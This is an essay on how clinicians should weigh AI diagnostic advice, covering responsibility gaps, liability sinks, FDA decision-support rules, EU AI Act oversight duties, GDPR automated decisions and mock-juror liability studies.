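Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a *rule of disagreement*. A physician makes a diagnosis, and a program gives a second opinion. Another physician's opinion is required only if the two disagree, so the first physician does not have to choose between the two opinions herself.

Their reason is that two physicians can discuss their disagreement. One can say that the shadow is too smooth for a tumour, and the other can change her mind. A program does not respond to such reasons, so the physician can neither persuade it nor learn why its diagnosis differs. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it with the colleague. They say that the physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis. But she would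 surely be foolish to ignore it, and the better the colleague's record, the more weight she should give it.

The rule saves a lot of work because a second physician would see only 260 of the 1,000 lesions in the example, those on which the dermatologist and the program disagree. If she were right about 80% of those, 928 of the final diagnoses would be correct, compared with 900 if the dermatologist always deferred to the program. But the disputed lesions are probably the difficult ones, and if she were right about only 60% of them, 876 diagnoses would be correct. Consulting her is more accurate than following the program only if she is right about more than 69% of the disputed lesions, and a hospital should check this before it adopts the rule.

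Following the rule also takes time, which the patient with the clot may not have. Pozzi and colleagues add that the second physician might suggest a third treatment, leaving three opinions to reconcile.

Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, make a different criticism of the rule, that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does when nobody yet knows who is right. In the example, the dermatologist and the program agree on 740 lesions and are both wrong about 20 of them, and the rule would catch none of these errors. There would be more such errors if the two tended to make the same mistakes. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, suggest a program that only responds to a diagnosis the physician has already made, to stop doctors from letting the program go first.

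In their early account of meaningful human control in hospitals, Braun and colleagues warned that the burden of proof might shift to clinicians who depart from a system's output. They thought this could be acceptable, depending on whether there is sound evidence that following the system serves the particular patient better than the alternatives, and whether clinician and patient discuss the remaining risks. That seems right. A doctor who overrules a program with a proven record should be able to give her reason, but a hospital that bought an untested program should not ask her for one.

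### The patient's right to refuse

The argument for deference concerns what the clinician should do, but the patient may not want an AI involved at all. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients may have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. Bjerring and Busch mention this right as one possible reason a practitioner need not follow a superior system.

The case for a patient's right to refuse an AI reading holds even when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Patients may already refuse an operation that would probably save their lives, so it would be odd if they could not refuse a more accurate reading of a scan. But they need an honest account of the added risk. If the program misses 10 cancers in 100 and the radiologist misses 20, the clinic should tell a woman this before she decides.

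It is less clear what a clinic owes a patient after she refuses the use of AI. If one radiologist serves a whole region, reading her scan without AI may delay another patient's. A right to refuse can require the clinic to leave the AI out where it reasonably can, without entitling her to an equally fast appointment. Patients are also unlikely to use this right if the clinic doesn't tell them that it uses AI.

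For many patients, being able to contest a result would be more useful than being able to refuse the AI. A man who accepts the program may still want to point out that it has the wrong medication on file or that his pain started earlier than recorded. To do so, he needs access to the information the program used and a person with the time and power to reconsider the result. His objection may also alert the doctor to important facts that the program didn't account for and that she would otherwise have missed.

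### What patients want

Many patients appear to want a doctor to make the final decision. Pozzi and colleagues say that patients may be more willing to accept AI if a human can overrule it, citing a 2021 questionnaire study by Lennartz and colleagues. That study is limited evidence because it took place at a single centre, before most people had used a chatbot. Braun and colleagues also describe patients as wanting AI to improve their care, preferably with a clinician still involved.

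Preferences of this kind are hard to interpret because the question usually doesn't mention any loss of accuracy. Almost anyone would say yes to "Should a doctor be able to overrule the computer?" Some might answer differently if told that the computer alone makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients, but 106 when a doctor can overrule it, as in one version of the earlier worked example. Others would still want the doctor, perhaps because they value having someone to talk to. A useful survey would give people figures like these and vary them to find out how much accuracy they would give up.

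Bjerring and Busch cite research which found that people with cancer vary in how much they want to take part in decisions. A patient who tells her doctor "just do what the computer thinks is best" is also expressing a preference, and the doctor can respect it after making sure the patient knows what the computer left out.

### Deferring on the facts

Pozzi and colleagues advise against any standard procedure for handling disagreements, because disagreements have too many different causes. But a doctor alone on a night shift needs some default, and limited deference is defensible despite the objections. If the program has outperformed clinicians like her on enough patients like the one she is treating, she should start from its answer to a factual question, such as whether there is a clot or how likely a bleed is. She should depart from that answer when she can name a fact that she has checked,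 that the program did not take into account, and that would clearly change the answer.

This default does not extend to the choice of treatment. With the small clot, the doctor would accept the program's estimates of the two risks after checking that they account for the kidney disease and the earlier bleeding. She would then tell the patient both risks and explain that her recommendation differs from the program's. The patient may choose full treatment, monitoring, or a short course of blood thinners, the compromise that Pozzi and colleagues describe.

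## Moral responsibility for a shared decision

A clinician who accepts a program's answers to factual questions will sometimes accept a wrong one. If she then sends a patient home with an undetected cancer, the patient will want to know who is responsible.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome. The first is that she knew, or should have known, what her action could lead to. The second is that she had control, meaning that she was free to act differently and could have changed the outcome by doing so.

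### How AI advice weakens both conditions

Suppose a dermatologist has 90 seconds for each photograph of a mole, and a program's output reads "benign, 96%". Both the opaque advice and the lack of time reduce what she knows and what she can do:

| | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque advice | She can't tell whether the program took account of how fast the mole grew | She can reject any result, but can't tell which results deserve it |
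| Time pressure | She can't look at last year's photographs | She can't call the patient in or ask a colleague |

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, describe the position of a doctor using an AI program as a no-win dilemma. The developer warns her to check the program's results, but also tells her that the program notices things she cannot. She is at fault if she follows a wrong result or rejects a right one. She may not be entirely free to ignore the program either, because a national body may have recommended it, the hospital may have paid for it, and her insurer and patient may expect her to use it.

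Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. Smith and colleagues discuss the program that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Any physician should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A physician who sent such a patient home on the program's advice could plausibly share responsibility with the developer.

### Blame, explanation and prevention

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about blame, but it can also be a request for an explanation or a question about whose job it is to prevent the next error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four forms of responsibility and describe how AI can leave a gap in each:

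| Form | What it involves | How a gap can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Nobody could have foreseen or prevented the error, so everyone has a valid excuse |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from an opaque program |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain its decisions to the public | A private contractor won't disclose how its software works |
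| Active responsibility | Preventing harm and promoting shared goals | People don't realise that prevention is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it |

Someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, recalls the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver should still apologise to the family and tell them what happened. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that this is because drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. In his view, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it had no such duty, and so owes no explanation.

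A doctor who follows wrong advice can be in the lorry driver's position, because she has a professional duty to prevent harm to her patients. She can explain her decision to rely on the program, for example by saying that it had a better record than she did. But she may be unable to explain the diagnosis itself if the patient asks why the program classified the mole as harmless.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that people can fail in their duty to prevent harm because they do not recognise it or because they cannot fulfil it. For example, a software manager may believe that side effects are someone else's concern. A dermatologist may know that she should question doubtful results but lack the training to do so, or give in to a superior who wants the queue cleared.

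### The argument for a responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, we usually know whom to hold responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses a candle as an example. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that this division breaks down for machines that learn. Applied to medicine, the argument is:

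1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. A learning system can change its own rules as it operates, so neither the developer nor the clinician can predict or control what it does with a particular patient.
3. The system cannot be responsible itself.
4. So when it harms a patient, there may be nobody who is responsible.

The third premise is the least controversial, since software cannot feel shame or suffer punishment. The second is more doubtful, because many medical programs don't rewrite their own rules and change only when the developer releases an update. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that systems that don't learn can also create responsibility gaps. A program that never changes can still be too opaque for anyone to predict its errors.

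Matthias's own medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. The example does not depend on the program learning during use. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy farmer who gets a false alarm may suffer months of fear and large bills. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame, because choosing the less dangerous kind of error was the best he could do.

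A human expert could check every result and take responsibility for it. Matthias replies that if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. That is a good reply for his rural clinic, but it does not apply to a hospital that buys a program to help the dermatologists it already has. Even so, their checks will achieve little if they have no time and cannot understand the results.

The first premise also doesn't specify what people have to know. Suppose a program misses 5 in 100 melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer, and a hospital expects to see 400 melanomas over the next few years. The hospital can foresee that the program will miss about 20 of them, but not in which patients. Smith and colleagues call such errors "foreseeably unforeseeable". The people who chose the program therefore can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't expect a particular error.

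They may still not deserve blame, because using the program may have been the right choice. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept some gaps in blame for this reason. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and we don't insist on finding a culprit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while for AI this is disputed.

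### The denial that medical AI creates a gap

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard and Ezio Di Nucci, deny that there is a responsibility gap. As Giubilini presents their case, a doctor who uses an opaque program chooses to use it, and its opacity is one more fact to consider when choosing. Human judgement is often opaque too. A doctor may not notice that a bias influenced her diagnosis, but we still hold her responsible for the diagnosis.

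Giubilini concludes that the denial of a responsibility gap succeeds only if responsibility means having to answer for the harm. The doctor caused the harm by relying on the program and had a duty to prevent it, so she must answer for it even if her answer fully excuses her. This leaves open whether anyone deserves blame, and Giubilini does not try to settle whether a gap exists.

In *Responsibility gaps and black box healthcare AI* (2023), Nyholm, Lang and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argue that opaque medical AI does create responsibility gaps. A doctor might defend herself by saying that she met the best standard of care because she used the more accurate tool. According to Giubilini, they object that this defence assumes the standard is good enough, which is the point in question. A program that misses 5 melanomas in 100 may be better than any dermatologist at the hospital, but patients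 could still reasonably have expected the hospital to arrange a second check.

Much of the dispute disappears once each side specifies which form of responsibility it means. For example, several people may owe a patient an explanation for a missed cancer even if nobody is to blame for it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) rejects the concept of a responsibility gap as defective and proposes two more precise concepts in its place, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

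### Many hands

Responsibility is often hard to assign because too many people contributed to the harm. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies had this problem long before AI.

Suppose the skin program finds 95 of every 100 melanomas overall, but only 70 of every 100 that lack the usual dark pigment. The developer trained it on few such melanomas and mentioned the lower figure in an appendix. The regulator approved the program based on the overall figure. The hospital allowed dermatologists 90 seconds per patient and did not tell them about the weakness. One dermatologist then confirmed the program's "benign" result for a pink spot that was a melanoma.

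Each of the four could have done something to prevent this. The developer could have added more pink melanomas to the training data, the regulator could have demanded separate figures, the hospital could have warned its staff, and the dermatologist could have asked to see the patient. If each step caught half of the cancers that got past the others, all four together would cut the number of such cancers that go undetected from 100 in 100 to about 6.

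Anyone who fails to act can therefore argue that it made little difference. One party's omission adds only about 6 missed cancers if the other three do their part, but 50 if none of them acts. We can't work out each party's share of the blame from its own conduct alone, because the effect of that conduct depends on what the others did.

Despite these many contributors, formal responsibility usually stays with the physician. She has final authority and is professionally accountable, but other people designed the system that shapes her decision, and she can neither fully inspect it nor govern it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a "responsibility paradox" in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, and propose dividing accountability among everyone who influences the decision.

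### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person, usually the one closest to the accident, who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Smith and colleagues argue that developers put clinicians in this position. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for each patient. An IBM consultant said that "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". If so, the doctor made the decision and is to blame. But hospitals had reason to buy the system only if it could process information in ways a doctor could not.

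In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to the law. A clinician can draw liability away from the people who built, bought or approved a system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to the driver of a semi-automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot handed control back less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared as a competing interest that he could become a liability sink himself.

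Misplaced blame also does clinicians harm that money cannot repair. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in errors often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the error can help them cope, but a doctor can learn little from an error that nobody can explain. This last point is a plausible prediction, but they cite no study of clinicians who used AI to support it.

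They suggest that the program could predict how the patient would fare under each option instead of recommending a treatment, and the doctor and patient could then decide together. They argue that the doctor could accept liability more comfortably if she understood more and had more say. Smith and colleagues are more sceptical. If the program calculates its probabilities opaquely and is supposedly more accurate than the doctor, she depends on those probabilities much as she would on a recommendation. The suggestion therefore helps with decisions that depend on the patient's values, but much less with a question such as whether a spot is cancer.

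### What physicians mean by final responsibility

Many physicians want the responsibility all the same. In the interviews at Ghent University Hospital, almost all argued that final responsibility should stay with a physician. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues identified three things that the physicians thought this required:

- The physician feels in charge.
- She has some idea of what lies behind a suggestion, though not necessarily of how the system works.
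- She can overrule the system at any time.

The physicians cared more about feeling in charge than about how much control they really had. Several even preferred a system that would let them overrule it only if they gave a reason. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that the physicians wanted a very limited form of control, which satisfies neither tracking nor tracing, the two conditions for meaningful human control.

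A dermatologist with 90 seconds per patient may feel in charge, see a short explanation and have a button to reject the result, but she cannot learn from any of these that the program is weak on pink melanomas. She can therefore still be a crumple zone, blamed for an error she lacked the knowledge to avoid. Physicians who claim final responsibility on these terms are agreeing to take that blame.

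The physicians were reacting to hypothetical systems and had little experience with real ones, so their views may have changed since. They also rarely gave ethical reasons. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues suspect that the demand comes partly from a wish to protect the profession and its self-image. That would make the demand understandable, but it wouldn't show that meeting it benefits patients.

Some physicians expect to be blamed whether or not they want the responsibility. In the interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient then died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault. Others thought the institution or developer might be liable.

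### One missed cancer in three versions

A 52-year-old teacher has a pink spot on her shoulder. It is a melanoma, but the hospital sends her home, and by the time another doctor finds the cancer a year later, it has spread. The program and the hospital are those of the earlier example, and the case has three versions:

- **She followed wrong advice.** The program classified the spot as benign, and the dermatologist agreed after 90 seconds.
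- **She overrode right advice.** The program flagged the spot as suspicious. The dermatologist had time to arrange a biopsy but thought it was eczema.
- **She never saw the case.** The hospital had authorised the program to discharge patients by itself.

Three proposals assign responsibility differently:

| | The clinician keeps it all | It follows actual control | Institutions assume it in advance |
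|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | The dermatologist | Mostly the developer and the hospital | The hospital and the developer explain and make amends |
| Overrode right advice | The dermatologist | Mostly the dermatologist | The same, though she may also deserve blame |
| Never saw the case | Nobody, or a clinician in name only | The hospital and the developer | The hospital and the developer explain and make amends |

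### If the clinician keeps it all

The main objection to holding only the clinician responsible is that she is blamed for errors she could not have recognised. In the first version, the developer knew of the weakness and the hospital could have known, but only the dermatologist would be responsible. In the third, either nobody would be responsible or it would be someone who only lent her name to the service, like a prescriber in Utah who has never seen the renewal issued under her name.

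A defender can reply that a clinician's job is to weigh all the advice she gets and detect errors in it. The patient also needs one person to turn to, and the clinician's employer will usually pay the compensation. Smith and colleagues answer that she can't detect errors in a system she can't scrutinise, and that a lawsuit hurts her even if she pays nothing. Developers would also have little reason to make their systems safer than their profits require.

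Patients could also be harmed. If the dermatologist protects herself by switching the program off, and she finds 85 of 100 melanomas without it, ten more of every 100 patients with melanoma will go home undiagnosed. The only part of the defence that holds is that the teacher needs one person to talk to. That is a good reason for the dermatologist to explain what happened, but not for blaming her.

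### If responsibility follows control

The second proposal rightly treats the three versions differently. In the version where the dermatologist overrode the program, she had time, a warning and a simple way to check. Even then, blame should depend on her reasons, not the outcome. If the spot looked like the eczema on the teacher's other arm, the override may have been sensible. If she dismissed the warning because she was tired of warnings, the override was careless, though a hospital that sent her hundreds of false alarms would share the fault.

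One objection is that the proposal rewards ignorance, because a hospital that never measures the program's errors could claim less responsibility than one that does. The reply is to ask what people should have known, as Smith and colleagues do. The developer chose to put the system into clinics and could foresee that it would sometimes be wrong and that a busy clinician would sometimes believe it. A "user beware" notice doesn't cancel the developer's responsibility, because the developer knows that clinicians won't catch every error. By the same test, a hospital that could have measured the error rate can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

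This test is better than assigning responsibility by the type of tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a legal rule of that kind, under which the developer is liable for an autonomous tool that someone used correctly and the clinician is liable for an assistive one. Under such a rule, the dermatologist in the first version would be fully responsible because she clicked "confirm", even though she had hardly more control than in the third.

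The harder objection is that control can be divided among so many parties that none has enough to be responsible. Suppose the developer had trained the program well, the hospital had warned its staff and allowed ten minutes per patient, and the melanoma still looked harmless to everyone. Nobody would then deserve blame, and supporters of the proposal can accept this, as Simpson and Müller do for bridges. But they still have to say who will explain the error to the teacher and help her.

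### If institutions assume it in advance

Nyholm and Lang propose that the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. The philosopher John Danaher calls this *responsibilisation*. For the skin program, the hospital and the developer could agree before the first patient arrives who will investigate errors, who will tell patients about them, and how both will contribute to compensation. Smith and colleagues also want the parties to agree beforehand on criteria for dividing responsibility, and suggest an insurance scheme to pool the risk.

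Critics can object that nobody becomes responsible for an error merely by volunteering. If the hospital did nothing wrong, its apology may look like public relations. And if the institution always takes responsibility, a careless dermatologist may escape blame.

The reply is that a promise can create duties, even though it cannot create guilt. A neighbour who agrees to look after a child owes the parents an explanation if the child gets hurt, even if she watched the child carefully. Similarly, the hospital would owe the teacher an explanation, help with her treatment and a serious attempt to prevent another case. The agreement need not excuse anyone, because the parties can still judge each person's blame by the control that person actually had. A dermatologist who ignored a clear warning would still be answerable for that.

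The agreement therefore works best as an addition to the second proposal. It has to be in place before the program is used, because after a missed cancer each party has a reason to argue that the others had more control.

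## Legal liability and the duty to supervise

An agreement between the hospital and the developer about who will compensate patients binds only the two of them. The teacher with the missed melanoma can still sue the hospital, the developer or the dermatologist, and a court would then apply the general law. Safety rules set conditions for selling and using a system, so they apply before anyone is harmed. According to Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, a safety rule that makes a physician the supervisor of a system does not itself make her liable, but it makes a court more likely to hold her liable when the system fails.

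### The US test for decision support

The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals such as an ECG, or patterns of repeated measurements.
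2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The first criterion excludes every program that analyzes ECGs, mammograms or photographs of moles, however closely a doctor supervises it. The third excludes software that advises patients directly, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

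Software that offers only one recommendation would normally fail the third criterion too. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, however, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples show how a small change can bring a program back under regulation:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates the program as a device |
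|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to surgery referral or other care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

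The second example closely resembles the Dutch back-pain tool. In the United States, a tool like it could probably reach clinics without FDA review.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they built and tested the program, which patients the data came from, and how well it works for different groups. This description would include a weakness like the skin program's on pink melanomas. The program should also flag missing or unexpected patient data.

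The FDA considers the fourth criterion unmet if the software is intended for time-critical decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA used to discuss such decisions under the third criterion. The move changed little, and the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

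The test depends on the software's intended use, not on how much time a hospital gives its staff. A program designed for unhurried treatment planning can therefore be exempt even if a hospital sends a physician 60 of its recommendations an hour.

A clinician can review the basis for a recommendation even if the program is more accurate than she is. But she is also supposed to rely primarily on her own judgement, and she would make more errors if she always preferred it to the more accurate program's. Deferring to the program would not break this law, because the test classifies software and does not regulate doctors. However, a developer who wants clinicians to defer should not get the exemption, which exists because clinicians can catch the program's errors.

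The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The FDA proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under this approach, a chatbot that explains a test result would be rated less risky than one that changes a patient's insulin dose.

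The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open which generative tools are devices and how much evidence each level of risk requires. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. That could bring useful products to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

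The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated version of the law from July 2026, the provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
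- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Hospitals have their own duties as "deployers". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. Xu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that Article 14 simply passes responsibility to the clinician.

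Article 14 does not clearly prohibit decision support from functioning fully autonomously, although Giorgetti and colleagues conclude that it does. Where the legislators wanted people to confirm each result, they wrote that requirement into the article. For example, at least two people must normally verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for medical systems, whose oversight only has to suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. A hospital that lets a program report normal X-rays could therefore argue that it complies if trained staff monitor the program and can reverse its reports or switch it off.

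A clinician who is less accurate than the system can still meet these requirements, because Article 14 requires her to be able to override it but doesn't require her to have better judgement. For example, she can know that a program is weak on pink melanomas even if it is better than she is at finding melanomas overall. The duty to be aware of over-reliance is less useful, because the trials with planted errors suggest that awareness alone may not prevent it.

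These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that this includes medical devices, for which the date was previously 2 August 2027. The legislators considered moving medical devices to a different part of the Act but kept them under the high-risk rules.

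Annex III of the Act lists some uses of AI as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for medical devices may still become narrower before 2028. According to the amending text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit where product law already offers equal protection.

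Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. This duty does not cover a program that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. A patient's right to refuse AI would therefore need support from another law or from hospital policy.

General-purpose chatbots may not be covered at all. Xu and colleagues describe how tools not certified as medical devices can gradually come to guide treatment without anyone deciding to use them for that. A doctor may first ask a chatbot to shorten her notes, then to suggest what she has overlooked, and finally to propose a drug.

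### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions allow such decisions to be based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place. When a hospital relies on consent, the patient must be able to give her own view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

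Discharging a patient who might have cancer very probably counts as a decision with a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR. A skin clinic that lets a program do this alone would therefore need the patient's consent or a suitable law. The clinic could avoid Article 22 by having a dermatologist make the decision, but European data protection authorities say that her involvement must be more than a token gesture and that she must have the authority and competence to change the result.

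In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a person's score can be an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a medical score, such as NarxCare's score for opioid misuse. If doctors in a European hospital almost always refused morphine to patients with a high score, the score could count as the decision even though a doctor signed each refusal.

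Under Article 22, the person who reconsiders a decision has to take the patient's objection seriously, for example that the spot has doubled in size since the photograph. She does not have to be better than the program at spotting melanomas.

### Who pays after an error

Most claims against doctors are for negligence. The patient must show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused harm. Giorgetti and colleagues explain that courts generally rely on medical experts to establish what the standard required. In the teacher's case, an expert would have to say what a competent dermatologist would have done with the photograph, the program's result and the time available. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent if a competent dermatologist could have made it too.

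Giorgetti and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to place the whole burden on the physician, because decision support differs from older technology. An X-ray records the state of the patient's body, and the physician interprets it. A decision support program also applies medical knowledge and proposes an answer she could follow without further reasoning.

Many programs propose a complete answer, but this does not show that anyone other than the physician should pay damages. A senior colleague can also propose a complete answer, and the legal question is then whether it was reasonable for the physician to rely on it. The same question makes sense for a program. Whether relying on the program was reasonable depends on how well it had been tested, what the physician knew about its weaknesses and whether she could have checked the result.

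Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and they can also be negligent themselves, for instance by buying an untested program. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that tells its physicians to check a program's results instead of examining patients fully, and then gives them so many patients that they accept nearly all of the results. The physicians may be named in a lawsuit over an error that the clinic made likely by designing the work this way. Giorgetti and colleagues warn of a "liability sponge", which is much the same idea as the liability sink.

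The developer may be liable for a defective product. Such claims have been difficult for patients in the United States, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that it warned the doctor, even if nobody warned the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest form of review. Most AI devices reach the market by less demanding routes, so this bar will usually not apply to them.

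Contracts can then shift the cost. Suppose a court awards the teacher $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the dermatologist, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the developer. If they are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the full amount from any of them. She collects it from the hospital, which could normally recover $500,000 from the developer. But if the hospital agreed to indemnify the developer against patients' claims, it bears that $500,000 too.

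The teacher receives the same amount either way. But under this kind of indemnity, the developer pays nothing for a weakness that only it can correct, so it has less reason to retrain the program. A hospital should therefore check who indemnifies whom before it buys a system, though a small clinic may not have the bargaining power to change the terms.

### Why the law may favour customary care

Whether a clinician is exposed depends on more than whether the advice was right. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen added the question of whether the advice matched the usual standard of care. The table assumes that a patient comes to harm only when the clinician makes the wrong choice:

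| The advice | She follows it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and customary | No harm | Harm, and she is highly exposed |
| Right, but unusual | No harm | Harm, but she is fairly safe |
| Wrong, but customary | Harm, but she is fairly safe | No harm |
| Wrong, and unusual | Harm, and she is highly exposed | No harm |

Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg and a program recommends 5 mg for a woman with poor kidney function. If the doctor gives 5 mg and the woman has a stroke because the dose was too low, an expert can testify that most doctors would have given 10 mg. If the doctor gives 10 mg and the woman bleeds because she needed only 5 mg, the expert can testify that most doctors would have done the same. Whether the program recommends the usual dose or a different one, a doctor whose patient is harmed is legally safer if she gave the usual dose.

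Fear of liability can discourage doctors from using a good program when it would help most. Suppose a program gives unusual advice for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 10 patients, all of whom have strong claims against her. A doctor who always gives customary care harms 90 patients but has less to fear from lawsuits, because their claims are weak.

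The law does not always protect customary practice this strongly. In the English case *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that a court may reject a common medical practice if it has no logical basis. Custom also changes. Giorgetti and colleagues note that physicians follow guidelines partly to lower their legal risk, so a guideline that recommends a program could make ignoring the program's advice legally risky. The table would still apply, but the customary dose for patients like this woman would then be 5 mg.

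### What mock jurors decided

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that ordinary people are less attached to customary care than the table implies. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios and judge the physician's decision. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed.

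When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it, which fits the table. But when the AI recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Participants seem to have considered both what the AI recommended and what was customary. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability law might discourage the use of AI less than people had feared.

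Later experiments tested radiologists who disagree with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued. The versions differed in whether the radiologist used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong:

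| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate given | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found it, with its error rate given | 49% |

Participants were much more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found the bleed. An AI that had missed it did not clearly help the radiologist, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. In a second scenario, about a missed cancer, disagreeing with the AI also counted against the radiologist, but the error rate made less difference.

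The AI's error rate matters because a trial concerns only one patient. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding and only 5 show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 flags is right 95 times, but only the 5 patients with a missed bleed can sue, and in each case the AI was right. A jury that does not hear about the 95 false alarms will think the AI is much more reliable than it is. A radiologist who expects this may order another scan whenever the AI flags one, which protects her but means patients spend more time and money.

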